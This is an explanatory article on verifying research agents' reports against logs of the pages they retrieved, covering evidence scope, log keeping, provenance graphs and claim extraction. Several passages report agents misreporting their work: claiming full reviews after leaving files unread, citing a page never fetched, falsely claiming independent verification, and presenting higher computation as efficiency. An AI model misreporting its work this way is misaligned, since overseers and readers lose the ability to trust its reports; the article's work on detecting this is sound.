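# Checking a research agent's report against the pages it retrieved

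## What a research agent's log contains and what the check asks

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and writes a report over many steps, choosing each step itself. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and others offer such systems, usually under the name "deep research". In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected reports from OpenAI's agent in July 2025 and counted an average of 88 cited and 39 uncited statements per report, more than most readers will check by hand.

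The software that runs an agent can keep a log of its searches, the text they returned, the agent's notes and the finished report. Comparing each statement in the report with the log shows which statements rest on something the agent read. The report alone does not reliably show this. In the tests reported in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading account that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

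### How the agent works

*Deep Research*, a survey of research agents (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), divides their work into four stages: planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. An agent usually alternates between developing questions and reading pages many times, because what it reads changes what it looks for next.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent's equipment to three actions. To search, the agent sends a query and receives a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a line or two about the page). To fetch, it sends an address and receives the text of that page. To stop, it ends the gathering and turns to writing. The pages it has gathered form an evidence pool D, and the agent produces the report r from the question q and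 that pool:

$r = f_\theta(q, D)$

The check is necessary because of θ, the model's parameters. A model retains many facts from its training, and nothing in the writing step forces it to draw a sentence from D instead. Yu and colleagues describe agents that run short of evidence for a slot in the outline and fill it from what the model learned in training, which they call synthesis hallucination.

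The research agent in this invented log is investigating what a free bus scheme in the made-up town of Easton Quay has achieved and what it costs.

| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noted a plan (start date, passengers, cost) and searched for "Easton Quay free buses passengers" | Ten results, among them the council's evaluation of the scheme and a newspaper article with the snippet "Cafés report busier Saturdays" |
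| 2 | Fetched the council's evaluation | Page text, including: "Free travel began on 1 March 2023. Buses carried 1.31 million passengers in the first year, against 1.06 million the year before." |
| 3 | Fetched the newspaper article | An error message: the site blocked the request |
| 4 | Searched for the cost and fetched the bus operator's annual report | Page text, including: "The council paid £2.1 million for the scheme in 2023–24." |

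The agent then wrote its report:

> Easton Quay's buses became free in March 2023, and passenger numbers rose by about 24% in the first year (council evaluation). The scheme cost the council £2.1 million in 2023–24 (council evaluation). Car traffic in the town centre fell by 6% in the scheme's first year. The neighbouring town of Sandford has since copied the scheme.

### The terms

The log is the complete stored record of one run, including failures such as the blocked request in step 3. Many papers call it a trajectory, which *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations. Only text that came from outside the agent can serve as evidence. If the agent had written "traffic down 6%" in its notes at step 2, that note would explain the origin of the report's sentence but would not support the claim.

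A claim is one statement from the report that a reader could check separately. The report on Easton Quay contains five claims: the start date, the rise in passengers, the cost, the fall in traffic and the copying by Sandford. A passage is a stretch of retrieved text, usually several sentences, that the checker compares with a claim.

Support, the relation between the two, needs a more careful definition. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) gave one in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* that later work has extended. Their definition concerns a sentence s, read at a time t, and a set P of parts of some larger body of text, such as a few paragraphs from the web. The pair (s, t) is attributable to P if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree with the statement "According to P, s". The definition includes the time because nobody can assess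 a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" without knowing when the speaker said it.

The definition allows some reasoning. The council's page gives passenger numbers of 1.31 million and 1.06 million but not the 24% figure. A reader who divides one by the other will agree that, according to the council, numbers rose by about 24%. People may dispute how much arithmetic and background knowledge a reader can use, and they will sometimes disagree about a particular claim.

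Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not ask annotators whether a statement is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite to back its answers with verbatim quotations. However, they told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if the raters happened to know it was false. That rule is sensible for training a model to give good answers, but it makes a report's score harder to interpret, because a low score could mean either that the passage does not support the claim or that the passage supports it but the rater knew it was false. For a log, it is more useful to say that a passage supports a claim if someone reading only that passage would accept the claim as stated.

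The last term is evidence scope, the set of pages the checker searches for support. A claim that fails in a narrow scope may pass in a wider one, so readers need to know the scope to interpret a verdict.

### Three places to look

The narrowest scope in common use is the page or pages that the report cites for a claim. Checking the claim against them shows whether a reader who follows the citation will find it confirmed. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, automated this check for 100 research tasks. A language model lists each statement in a report with the address it cites and merges duplicates. The system then downloads the cited page, and the model judges whether it gives enough evidence for the statement. Citations passed this test 78% of the time for OpenAI's agent, 81% for Google's Gemini, 84% for Grok and 90% for Perplexity. Li and colleagues, using different tasks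 and a different judge model, got 79% for OpenAI's agent and 73% for Gemini. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 newer models and found that factual accuracy remains the weakest point even though the links generally work and lead to relevant pages, so a link to a page on the right subject is weak evidence that the claim is accurate.

A cited-page check needs no log, but the checker may download a page the agent never opened. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents such a case. An agent's report cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the "primary source" for six ratings of the company. A search of the log showed that the agent had never fetched that address. It had tried two other addresses on the same site a total of 25 times without success. Even if the cited page had contained all six ratings, the agent would not have got them by reading it.

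Checking a claim against every page in the log, rather than only the page it cites, tests whether the agent read anything that supports it. For example, the report cites the council's evaluation for the cost of the bus scheme, but the evaluation does not mention cost, so the claim fails the cited-page check. The operator's annual report, which the agent fetched in step 4, contains the figure. The claim is therefore misattributed, and with a corrected citation it would match what the agent read. No page in the log mentions car traffic, so the traffic claim has no support in the log. Some papers call this a fabrication.

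The narrow scope is still needed alongside the wider one. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers in which AI agents reported their own experiments. Most of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files, but the papers attributed them to the wrong source. A test that searched only for the number, anywhere in the files, accepted between 87% and 95% of these misattributed figures. A web log also contains many unrelated numbers, so a "2.1 million" somewhere in it may not refer to buses.

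The widest scope is the open web, where a check can test whether a claim is true, as far as other sources can show. Li and colleagues checked uncited statements this way. Two Gemini models with web access each gave three verdicts on a statement, and the majority decided. In *MiroEval* (2026), by the company MiroMind, a checking agent searches for evidence on every claim and labels the claim right, wrong, conflicting or unknown. A web check works without citations or a log, so it cannot show whether the agent reached a correct claim through research or by guessing.

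*MiroEval* scored reports for factual accuracy, checked against the web, and for traceability, meaning how well their main conclusions trace back to the recorded research. On text-only tasks, the 13 systems scored between 63.7 and 83.3 for accuracy and between 36.8 and 63.3 for traceability. The gap is hard to interpret because the accuracy score is a share of claims, while the traceability score is a judge model's rating of the main findings. The rankings are more informative, with Alibaba's Qwen agent fifth of the 13 for accuracy but second to last for traceability. The traceability scores may be low partly because the systems did not log all of their reasoning or steps, a possibility that *MiroEval* raises.

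### Support and truth

Suppose some further facts about Easton Quay that the agent never saw. The council's final accounts put the cost of the scheme at £2.6 million, because the operator's report left out a late payment. The county's traffic counts do show a 6% fall in the town centre. Sandford's council debated free buses and voted against them. The claims in the report then cover every combination of support and truth:

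| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The log supports it** | Free travel began in March 2023 | The scheme cost £2.1 million |
| **The log does not support it** | Car traffic fell by 6% | Sandford copied the scheme |

The cost claim passes the log check but is wrong, because the agent accurately reported the operator's figure and the error was already on the page. Comparing the report with the log cannot reveal this error. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) is about this kind of failure, in which misleading pages lead an agent to false conclusions. Its instructions for judging a retrieved page tell the judge model to search the open web, and allow a verdict of "fabricated" only if neither the model's memory nor a live search can corroborate the page's central claim. Menick and colleagues found the same problem in 2022. On questions designed to trip models up, GopherCite could find misleading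 quotations for its answers, sometimes in authoritative sources.

The traffic claim is right, although it fails the log check. Perhaps the model remembered it from training. *Beyond fabrication* gives a reason not to treat every failed claim as an invention. Its checker certified only 23% of the claims it evaluated. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 certified claims they judged, so the certificates were useful. But treating every uncertified claim as false would have rejected more sound claims than unsound ones. "Claim without support in the log" is therefore a better name than "fabrication" for a claim that fails the check.

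The failed check was still worth making, because the log contains no evidence for either the traffic claim or the Sandford claim. A reader can't tell the two apart from the log alone and has to look further before relying on either.

A single answer can mix these cases. *Orbit AI* (2026), which evaluates agents on questions about a company's documents, separates correctness (the response contains the expected answer) from faithfulness (the available evidence supports the response's claims). It notes that a response can contain both the expected values and unsupported claims. So the check has to judge each claim separately, even when the main answer is correct.

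When a report makes claims about the research itself, a complete log is the best evidence of whether they are true, as well as whether they are supported, because it records the events they describe. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify an essay. The agent gave the correct title, but it also claimed in its report that it had independently verified seven talks and all the constraints in the question. The log did not support that claim. Many of the model set-ups that looked for errors in this run reported none, apparently because the title was correct.

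### How the check developed

Before 2025, research on attribution mostly dealt with short texts and a handful of sources. Rashkin and colleagues asked trained annotators to apply the "according to" test to conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables, and Menick and colleagues then built a model that quotes its evidence. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) examined products already in public use. Human raters found that citations fully supported only 58.7% of the statements from Bing Chat and 67.6% of those from NeevaAI, a rival search engine. Automatic versions of the test appeared in the same years, and *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) outlines two of them. AutoAIS replaces the annotator with an entailment model, a small classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. AttrScore uses a fine-tuned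 language model and has separate labels for statements that the citation contradicts and statements that go beyond what the citation supports.

*DeepResearch Bench* and *ReportBench* applied the method to long reports in 2025. They checked cited pages partly because, as Du and colleagues explain, the inner workings of commercial agents are hidden, which leaves the report as the main thing to assess. That December, *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) objected that a score for the final report alone does not reflect how well an agent searches and reasons. Work in 2026 began to use the log. Chen and colleagues score the whole trajectory for efficiency and for recovery from false leads, but still compare each claim only with the evidence cited for it. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, look for a failed claim's support in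 everything the agent retrieved. These methods require access to the log. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

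## Keeping a complete record of what the agent saw

If a log leaves out a page that the agent read, every claim based on that page will look unsupported. If the log includes text that never reached the model, the checker will wrongly conclude that the agent read it. Both errors are easiest to prevent while the agent is running, since some of the material disappears when the run ends.

### What to store at each step

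The software that runs the agent should write a record for every search, every fetch and every message between models. For the free bus investigation, the records would look like this:

| What to store | Example from Easton Quay | Why the checker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The query, word for word | "Easton Quay free buses passengers" | It shows what the agent looked for, and what it never looked for |
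| The whole result list in order, with titles, addresses and snippets | Ten results, one with the snippet "Cafés report busier Saturdays" | A snippet is text the model received, so it can support a claim |
| The address of each page requested | The address of the council's evaluation | It connects a citation in the report to a page in the log |
| The date and time | 3 June 2025, 14:02 | It fixes the version of the page and the meaning of words like "last year" |
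| The page text exactly as the model received it | "Free travel began on 1 March 2023 …" | This is the main evidence |
| Errors | The newspaper's site blocked the request | The agent did not read this page |
| Notes, and messages between sub-agents | "Find start date, passengers, cost" | They show where a claim came from, but they are not evidence for it |

The last row matters most for agents that divide the work. A manager model sends questions to sub-agents, which search, read pages and send back summaries. The manager may then write the report without seeing any of the pages. A log of the manager's conversation alone would contain these summaries but not the pages, so the log should also include each sub-agent's searches and page text. A reviewer can then tell whether a mistake was on the page or was introduced when a sub-agent summarised it.

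Each record should also have an identifier that never changes, so that other records can point to it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent's paper that credits a new method with a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, while the results on file show a smaller gain or none. In an ordinary trace, the claim may be inside a long model output, while the evidence is a file path in a tool's response. If both have identifiers and are linked, a reviewer can list the unsupported claims and go straight to the result linked to each one.

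In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) ask for an identifier, an address, an excerpt and a timestamp for each source. An excerpt can show that a source supports a claim, but a checker needs all the text the model received to establish that a claim is unsupported, because the support may be outside the excerpt.

### Fetched text and delivered text

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the tool that fetches a page may pass on just part of it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, describe a system that shortens what the agent sees at several points. Their agent has to identify the one scientific paper that fits a question. To look inside a paper, it sends a query to a tool that searches the full text and returns up to three windows of text, each with at most eight lines on either side of a match and at most 1,800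 characters. Later in the run, the software generally replaces older results with summaries.

The saved records are shorter still, each holding up to the first 1,800 characters of the latest response, although three full windows could total 5,400. The saved messages also leave out some text returned earlier. Li and Zhao could therefore count the papers the agent had looked into, but could not reconstruct everything the model read.

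A checker's verdict can depend on whether it uses the full document or only the text delivered to the model. Suppose the council's evaluation of the bus scheme were 60 pages long and reprinted the county's traffic counts on page 41, but the tool passed only the first ten pages to the model. A checker using the whole document would find support for the 6% fall in traffic, even though the agent never saw page 41 and must have got the figure from somewhere else. Checking against the delivered text would correctly show no support. The full document is still worth keeping under a separate label, because someone revising the report could use page 41 to supply the missing citation.

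The log should keep each summary next to the text it condenses, because a model writes the summaries and may make mistakes. For example, the bus operator's page gives £2.1 million as the payment for 2023–24. If the agent's summary changed this to "£2.1 million a year" and the report repeated it, the claim would match the summary, and a checker could find the mistake only by reading the original passage.

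### Stored copies and later downloads

Checks that use only the report, such as the one in *DeepResearch Bench*, download each cited page after the agent has finished. By then the page may have changed: a council may have corrected a figure, or a newspaper may have put the article behind a paywall. A claim can then fail even though the agent copied it correctly, or pass because somebody has since added the missing fact. A copy saved when the agent read the page avoids both problems, and it gives everyone who repeats the check the same evidence.

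Old search results are even harder to recover than old pages, because search engines keep changing their rankings. Rerunning the agent does not help much, since the model may make different choices the second time, as Rasheed and colleagues point out.

A fresh download still shows what a reader who follows the citation today will see. If the stored copy supports a claim and the live page does not, the agent reported its source accurately, but readers can no longer confirm the claim by following the citation. The checker should therefore base its verdict on the stored copy and report the state of the live page separately. Storage is unlikely to be a problem, since the text of a hundred web pages usually takes up no more than a few megabytes. Copyright may make it harder to share the log with outsiders.

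### Pages in the results and pages the agent opened

The Easton Quay agent's first search returned ten results, and the agent tried to open two. The titles and snippets of the other eight still reached the model. A log that listed all ten results as "sources" would greatly exaggerate what the agent had read.

In Li and Zhao's definition of the stages, retrieval occurs when the search system ranks the target paper among its top N results for a query. Exposure occurs when the paper's identifier appears in a result list that the model receives. Inspection occurs when the agent runs a search inside that paper. A failed search counts too, so the agent may have inspected a paper without getting any evidence from it.

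Li and Zhao compared five search policies on 540 questions and found that the agent often didn't look inside the right paper even when it appeared in the search results. With short keyword queries, the right paper appeared in the results on 476 questions, but the agent looked inside it on only 191. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent didn't look inside it in 83 of 175 cases. The exact figures may not carry over to other agents, because every run requested the same model and the researchers had made sure that the search collection contained the target papers. But they are a good reason not to assume that an agent has read every paper in its search results.

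Li and Zhao also tried a rule that made the agent look inside a paper after each search, unless it had already inspected every paper in the latest results. The agent ran 27.4% more searches inside papers, yet it inspected the right paper on 199 questions, only eight more than before. It answered 133 questions correctly with the rule and 133 without it, but 60 of the questions it got right each way were ones it got wrong the other way. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), which audits biomedical research agents, defines separate records for the documents an agent retrieved, the documents it read and the sentences it cited, because two runs can score equally on quality while differing in all of these.

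A log used to check a report must also show whether the text of each page arrived. By analogy with Li and Zhao's definition, the newspaper article about Easton Quay would count as inspected because the agent requested it, but the site blocked the request. The model received only a snippet of the article, which is enough to support "a newspaper reported that cafés were busier on Saturdays" but not any figure for the increase or any explanation of it.

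### Cleaning the log

Raw logs are long and untidy. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* collected 2,790 of them from two agent frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent, and found retries, usage records, message wrappers and scheduling details mixed in with the research. TELBench, the paper's test of whether a checker can locate errors in a run, therefore required a common format.

The researchers first combined each tool call with its result, so that a search and the list it returned became one unit. If a log was already in time order, the units stayed in that order. Logs with sub-agents needed reordering, because the manager's messages were on one level and the sub-agents' work was on another. The researchers put the sub-agents' actions in the order they ran and treated the manager's messages mainly as summaries of context. This arrangement also helps with checking evidence, because it keeps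 page text with the action that fetched it and prevents readers from mistaking the manager's account for a source.

The researchers then cut each sequence into spans, stretches of the run that each serve one local goal. A new span starts when the agent changes its search target, the candidates or period it is considering, the test it is applying or the aim of its reasoning. Rewritten queries and retries with the same goal stay in the same span. In the Easton Quay log, the search for passenger numbers and the search for the cost would probably form separate spans. Language models helped audit unusual cases and a sample of the rest, but a person had to inspect a boundary before anyone changed it.

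Spans make a long run readable, but the raw log is still necessary. Failed requests, which look like clutter, helped show that an agent had never opened the Volkswagen page it called its "primary source". Each unit in the cleaned version should therefore point to the raw records behind it. Cleaning also can't fill gaps in the log. Some logs collected for TELBench had missing records or incomplete tool outputs, which was one reason for filtering the runs before choosing the final 1,000.

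Outsiders who study commercial agents often have no logs. Zhan and colleagues reconstructed logs for their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, from what the providers' web interfaces displayed. Their programs read each page's HTML and used language models to separate the reasoning and web addresses into rounds of planning, searching and summarising. The researchers then compared the result with the page as a user would see it, to check whether the programs had added, dropped or misordered anything.

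This comparison was part of an audit of 20 runs that also covered later stages of the evaluation. Language models had split the runs into about 8,800 small units, and two annotators checked them. In the first round, 71% of the units they reviewed had discrepancies. After two rounds of corrections, about 4% had minor ones. These figures combine mistakes in reading the web page with mistakes made later, but they suggest that the first version of an automatically rebuilt log is unreliable.

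Even a perfect program would recover only what the provider displays, so Zhan and colleagues call their reconstructed logs "observable proxies". Grok's interface hid its planning steps, so they could not score its planning. Of the six agents they tested, only those from Google, OpenAI and Salesforce exposed enough intermediate plans or summaries to trace how one error led to another. A displayed web address also does not show which part of the page reached the model. If a claim has no support in such a log, the support may be in something the provider left out, so the verdict should be more tentative than one based on a full log.

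### Whether logs are enough

Rasheed and colleagues argue that even a complete log is not enough, because it records an agent's actions and outputs but not why the agent made a choice or how a piece of evidence supports a claim. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In one project, its goal was to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. The new method was more accurate, but it used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The system's paper presented this as improved efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to understand what had happened, and found no record of why the system had counted higher accuracy as efficiency.

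Rasheed and colleagues would call an agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than the agent spent producing them. The reviewers may use the report, the cited sources and a structured graph. An agent is not auditable if reviewers have to repeat its experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from logs by hand.

The agent would build the graph as it works. Source nodes contain excerpts from retrieved pages. Reasoning nodes contain inferences, each labelled as deduction, induction or synthesis. Claim nodes contain the report's statements and their positions in the text. Each link between nodes has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each "supports" link has a number from 0 to 1 for how strong the support is. A reviewer can start from any claim and follow the links back to its sources.

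Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for such a graph, which they call the Auditable Autonomous Research standard. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that have a complete path back to sources. If C is the set of claims and π(c) is the path behind claim c, then

$\mathrm{PCov} = \dfrac{|\{c \in C : \pi(c)\ \text{is complete}\}|}{|C|}$

Provenance soundness concerns citations. Let P be the set of all pairs (c, s) in which claim c cites source s, and let v(c, s) be a score from 0 to 1 for how well the source supports the claim. Soundness is the share of pairs whose score is above a threshold τ, which depends on the field:

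$\mathrm{PSnd} = \dfrac{1}{|P|} \displaystyle\sum_{(c,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[v(c,s) > \tau\right]$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not.

The report on Easton Quay has five claims. A good graph would connect the start date and the passenger numbers to the council's evaluation, and the cost to the operator's annual report. The traffic and Sandford claims would have no path to a source, so coverage is 3/5. Three of the claims have citations, all to the council's evaluation, and the citation for the cost is wrong, so soundness is 2/3. The traffic and Sandford claims don't affect soundness because they have no citations. An agent could raise its soundness by deleting its weakest citations, so neither measure is reliable on its own.

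Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports. If the agent had also fetched the council's final accounts, which put the cost at £2.6 million, and had still reported only £2.1 million, it would score zero for that conflict. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim using the graph and the sources. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as an easier substitute for timing people.

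*From Fluent to Verifiable* calls itself a perspective, and its example values are illustrative, drawn from a single worked question with four sources and three claims. An agent that keeps no record of its reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage and 0.25 for soundness, and one that builds the graph scores 1.0 for both. The paper explains the 0.25 in two ways, once as one valid citation pair out of four and once as one claim out of four with a complete path, although there are only three claims. The measures are clearly defined and useful, but the example is not evidence that agents that build such graphs produce better-supported reports.

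Few people on the other side of the dispute defend the raw log as a way to present a run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, notes that logs give the order of events but that analyzing what depends on what requires a graph. *Atlas* (2026), a tool for making sense of long runs, is also based on the view that chronological logs represent them poorly. The two sides disagree about whether the agent has to build the graph during the run or someone else can build it from the log afterwards.

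The best evidence for rebuilding the record afterwards comes from *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its method first uses an ordinary program to extract every query from the log, along with its results and the pages the agent opened. A language model then goes through the queries one at a time to identify which earlier results helped to form each one. Finally, the method splits the agent's answer into facts, such as names, dates and numbers, and links each fact to the smallest set of searches that supports it. If a fact has no source in the log, the method attributes it to prior knowledge.

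Sang and colleagues compared the results with 100 graphs annotated by people. They scored the links by F1, which combines the share of the program's links that are right with the share of the true links that it found. The program scored between 0.814 and 0.860 out of 1, depending on the language model it used. A score based on the graphs also ranked a correct run above an incorrect one about 85% of the time, more often than a language model did when it judged the raw log directly. But these runs answered short questions. A long report contains many more claims, and the links might be harder to recover.

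Other methods also work from existing logs. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) start with exact matches, such as a file name in one tool's output that reappears in a later request. They then look for weaker matches in meaning and let a language model propose corrections. They keep the three kinds of link distinct so that a reviewer knows how far to trust each one. Their links connect tool calls with files and data rather than claims with evidence, and so far they have annotated only ten runs for testing. DRIFT, the error-finding method in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, is closer to what a report check needs. It uses only the text of the log to list an agent's claims, where each one first appears and which later steps rely on it.

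Building the graph during the run also has problems. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that must attach each basic claim to an existing result and write down how it derives further conclusions. The software's check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth", so the agent can still attach a misleading description to a real result. Somebody therefore has to inspect the link. The written reasoning is no more reliable, because an agent that falsely reports having verified seven talks could repeat that falsehood in a reasoning node.

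For checking a finished report, the case for the log seems stronger. The checker has to decide whether something the agent read supports a claim, and a complete log contains both the claim and the text. Even with The AI Scientist, the evaluators found the contradiction from the code and logs. This was laborious because they did it by hand, and automatic reconstruction should reduce that work. Neither a log nor a graph can fully explain why an agent preferred one reading of the evidence, since both depend on what the agent wrote about its own reasoning. Rasheed and colleagues also argue that checks after the run come too late to stop errors from building up. That is a good reason to check claims during the run as well, but it does not make a log inadequate for checking the report.

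If a page the agent read is missing from the log, no later method can restore its text, and the method of Sang and colleagues will attribute a fact from that page to the model's memory.

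## Splitting the report into claims

One sentence in a report can contain several claims, each supported by a different page or by none. The checker therefore needs a list of separate claims before it can compare the report with the log. A language model usually writes this list. If it changes the meaning of a claim, the judge will assess something that isn't in the report.

### A bad split and a good one

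Suppose the agent had opened its report by introducing Easton Quay's free bus scheme, and had then written:

> In its first year, passenger numbers on buses after 7 p.m. rose by 40% (council evaluation), and it cost the council £2.1 million in 2023–24 (operator's annual report).

Suppose also that the council's evaluation gives this 40% rise for evening buses and a rise of about 24% for all buses. The 40% figure then applies only to buses that run after 7 p.m. "It" refers to the scheme in the previous sentence, and each half of the sentence containing "it" has its own citation.

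A model with instructions to make every claim as short as possible might return this list:

- Passenger numbers rose by 40%.
- The rise was on buses after 7 p.m.
- It cost £2.1 million.
- The cost was in 2023–24.

The claim that passenger numbers rose by 40% is now wrong, although the report's sentence was right. Nobody can check "It cost £2.1 million" without knowing what "it" refers to. The claims have also lost their citations, so the checker can't tell whether the agent cited the right page.

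A better split cuts the sentence only where it joins statements that could be true or false independently. The only such place is at "and", because the cost could be wrong while the passenger figure is right. The extractor keeps "on buses after 7 p.m." and "in 2023–24" with the numbers they limit, replaces "its" and "it" with the name of the scheme, and copies each citation to the claim it follows.

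| Claim | Citation |
|---|---|
| In the first year of Easton Quay's free bus scheme, passenger numbers rose by 40% on buses after 7 p.m. | Council evaluation |
| Easton Quay's free bus scheme cost the council £2.1 million in 2023–24. | Operator's annual report |

If the agent had put both citations at the end of the sentence, their position would not show which page was cited for which claim. In that case, the extractor should attach both citations to both claims.

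### Requirements and the two-pass procedure

Zhan and colleagues require each claim in DeepHalluBench to be indivisible, keep its conditions, be objectively checkable and make sense without the surrounding text. The first two requirements can conflict, because a model that keeps splitting a claim will eventually separate it from one of its conditions. Their prompt therefore allows a split only between truly parallel items. For example, "Meta has roles in Menlo Park and Seattle" becomes two claims, but "the oldest closed issue in the target module with the specified label" stays whole because the label helps identify the issue.

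A language model first reads a paragraph of the report and lists its claims. A second prompt then revises the list, splitting any parallel items that remain and replacing leftover pronouns. For example, "The position focuses on experimenting with neural network architectures" becomes a claim about a research post at DeepMind. The prompt removes web addresses from the claims, but the system records which citations belong to each one.

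If the context does not show what a pronoun refers to, the second pass discards the claim. That avoids checking a guess, but the statement then disappears from the results. Claimify, the method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), handles this more openly by labeling such a sentence "Cannot be disambiguated". One example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Claimify also puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reviewer can see what the model added. A report checker could usefully use both the label and the brackets, and list the sentences it could not interpret.

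### How the requirements developed

The usual starting point is FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. It breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and reports the share that a source supports. But deciding when a fact is small enough is hard. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California and New York can be split into two claims, and that further splitting eventually produces "California exists".

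Later methods choose more carefully what to extract and how much context to keep. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and keeps details of time and place. Molecular Facts (2024) tries to add only enough context to show which person or thing a claim is about. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this method forces the model to resolve every ambiguity from memory, which can introduce errors. Claimify first selects the checkable content of a sentence, then resolves ambiguity using the question and the surrounding text, and finally splits the sentence into claims.

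Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to keep a claim's context without rejecting the whole claim over one wrong detail. For the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", they store the population as the core statement and attach the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the other two parts still count as supported. In a test on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, scoring the parts separately brought the results slightly closer to human scores. With the largest Qwen model, the average gap fell from 0.092 to 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1.

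### What extractors get wrong

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three earlier methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all four. They checked whether each claim followed from the original text. They also broke the sentences into smaller elements to measure how much of the checkable content the claims covered and how much of the uncheckable content they left out.

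| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable elements covered | Uncheckable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the text, but they left out nearly half of the checkable content. VeriScore would therefore look excellent if it were judged only on the accuracy of the claims it extracted. DnD covered the most, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text.

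Missing context was a problem for every method. To measure it, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web separately for both versions and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine, though some of these differences may come from the separate searches rather than the wording. In another 7% to 10% of cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. Their example is a sentence describing a man named Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the extractor shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about someone who designs buildings will support it.

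Newer models have reduced some of these errors. Liu and colleagues tested three methods with a 2026 Qwen model and found that over 99% of claims from the biographies followed from the text. On 200 longer answers about more abstract subjects, the figure ranged from 91% to 99%, depending on the method and on which model judged the claims. RefChecker, which reduces each fact to a subject, a relation and an object, extracted 5,198 claims from those answers, while VeriScore extracted 10,686. Two checkers can therefore report different shares of supported claims for the same text even if their judges never disagree.

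*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct measurement of how completely models extract claims from research reports. People extracted 728 claims from two reports by hand, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini recovered between 89% and 92% of them. The models listed five or six claims per paragraph, while people listed about seven. Two reports are a small sample, but even at 92% recovery, a model would miss about 30 claims in a report of that length.

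A cheaper model may miss many more claims. *Peerify* (2026), which checks claims made in peer reviews, measured an F1 of 0.707 for the small model Qwen3-4B and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini, and most of the gap came from missed claims. The project still used the small model because running larger models on so much text gets expensive. Precision is harder to measure because, as *PaperTrail* (2026) notes, no dataset lists every atomic claim in its texts. A valid claim can therefore count as an error because the reference list is coarser.

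### How extraction errors change the verdict

A false alarm occurs when the checker rejects a statement that the log supports. A false pass occurs when an unsupported statement passes, either because the judge accepts it or because it never reaches the judge. The same kind of extraction error can cause both.

| Error | False alarm | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | "Rose by 40% on buses after 7 p.m." becomes "rose by 40%", which conflicts with the 24% rise for all buses. | The report wrongly gives 24% for buses after 7 p.m. The claim becomes "rose by 24%", which matches the figure for all buses. |
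| Merged claims | The start date and the cost stay in one claim, and no single page supports both. | The start date, the passenger figure and the fall in traffic stay in one claim. Support for the first two hides the lack of support for the third. |
| Missed claim | The claim gets no verdict, but leaving out supported claims makes the report's score look worse. | "Sandford has since copied the scheme" never reaches the judge. |

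Whether merged claims cause false alarms depends on how the checker searches. DeepHalluBench counts a claim as supported only if at least one document supports it, so a claim that combines facts from two pages can fail even when both facts are correct.

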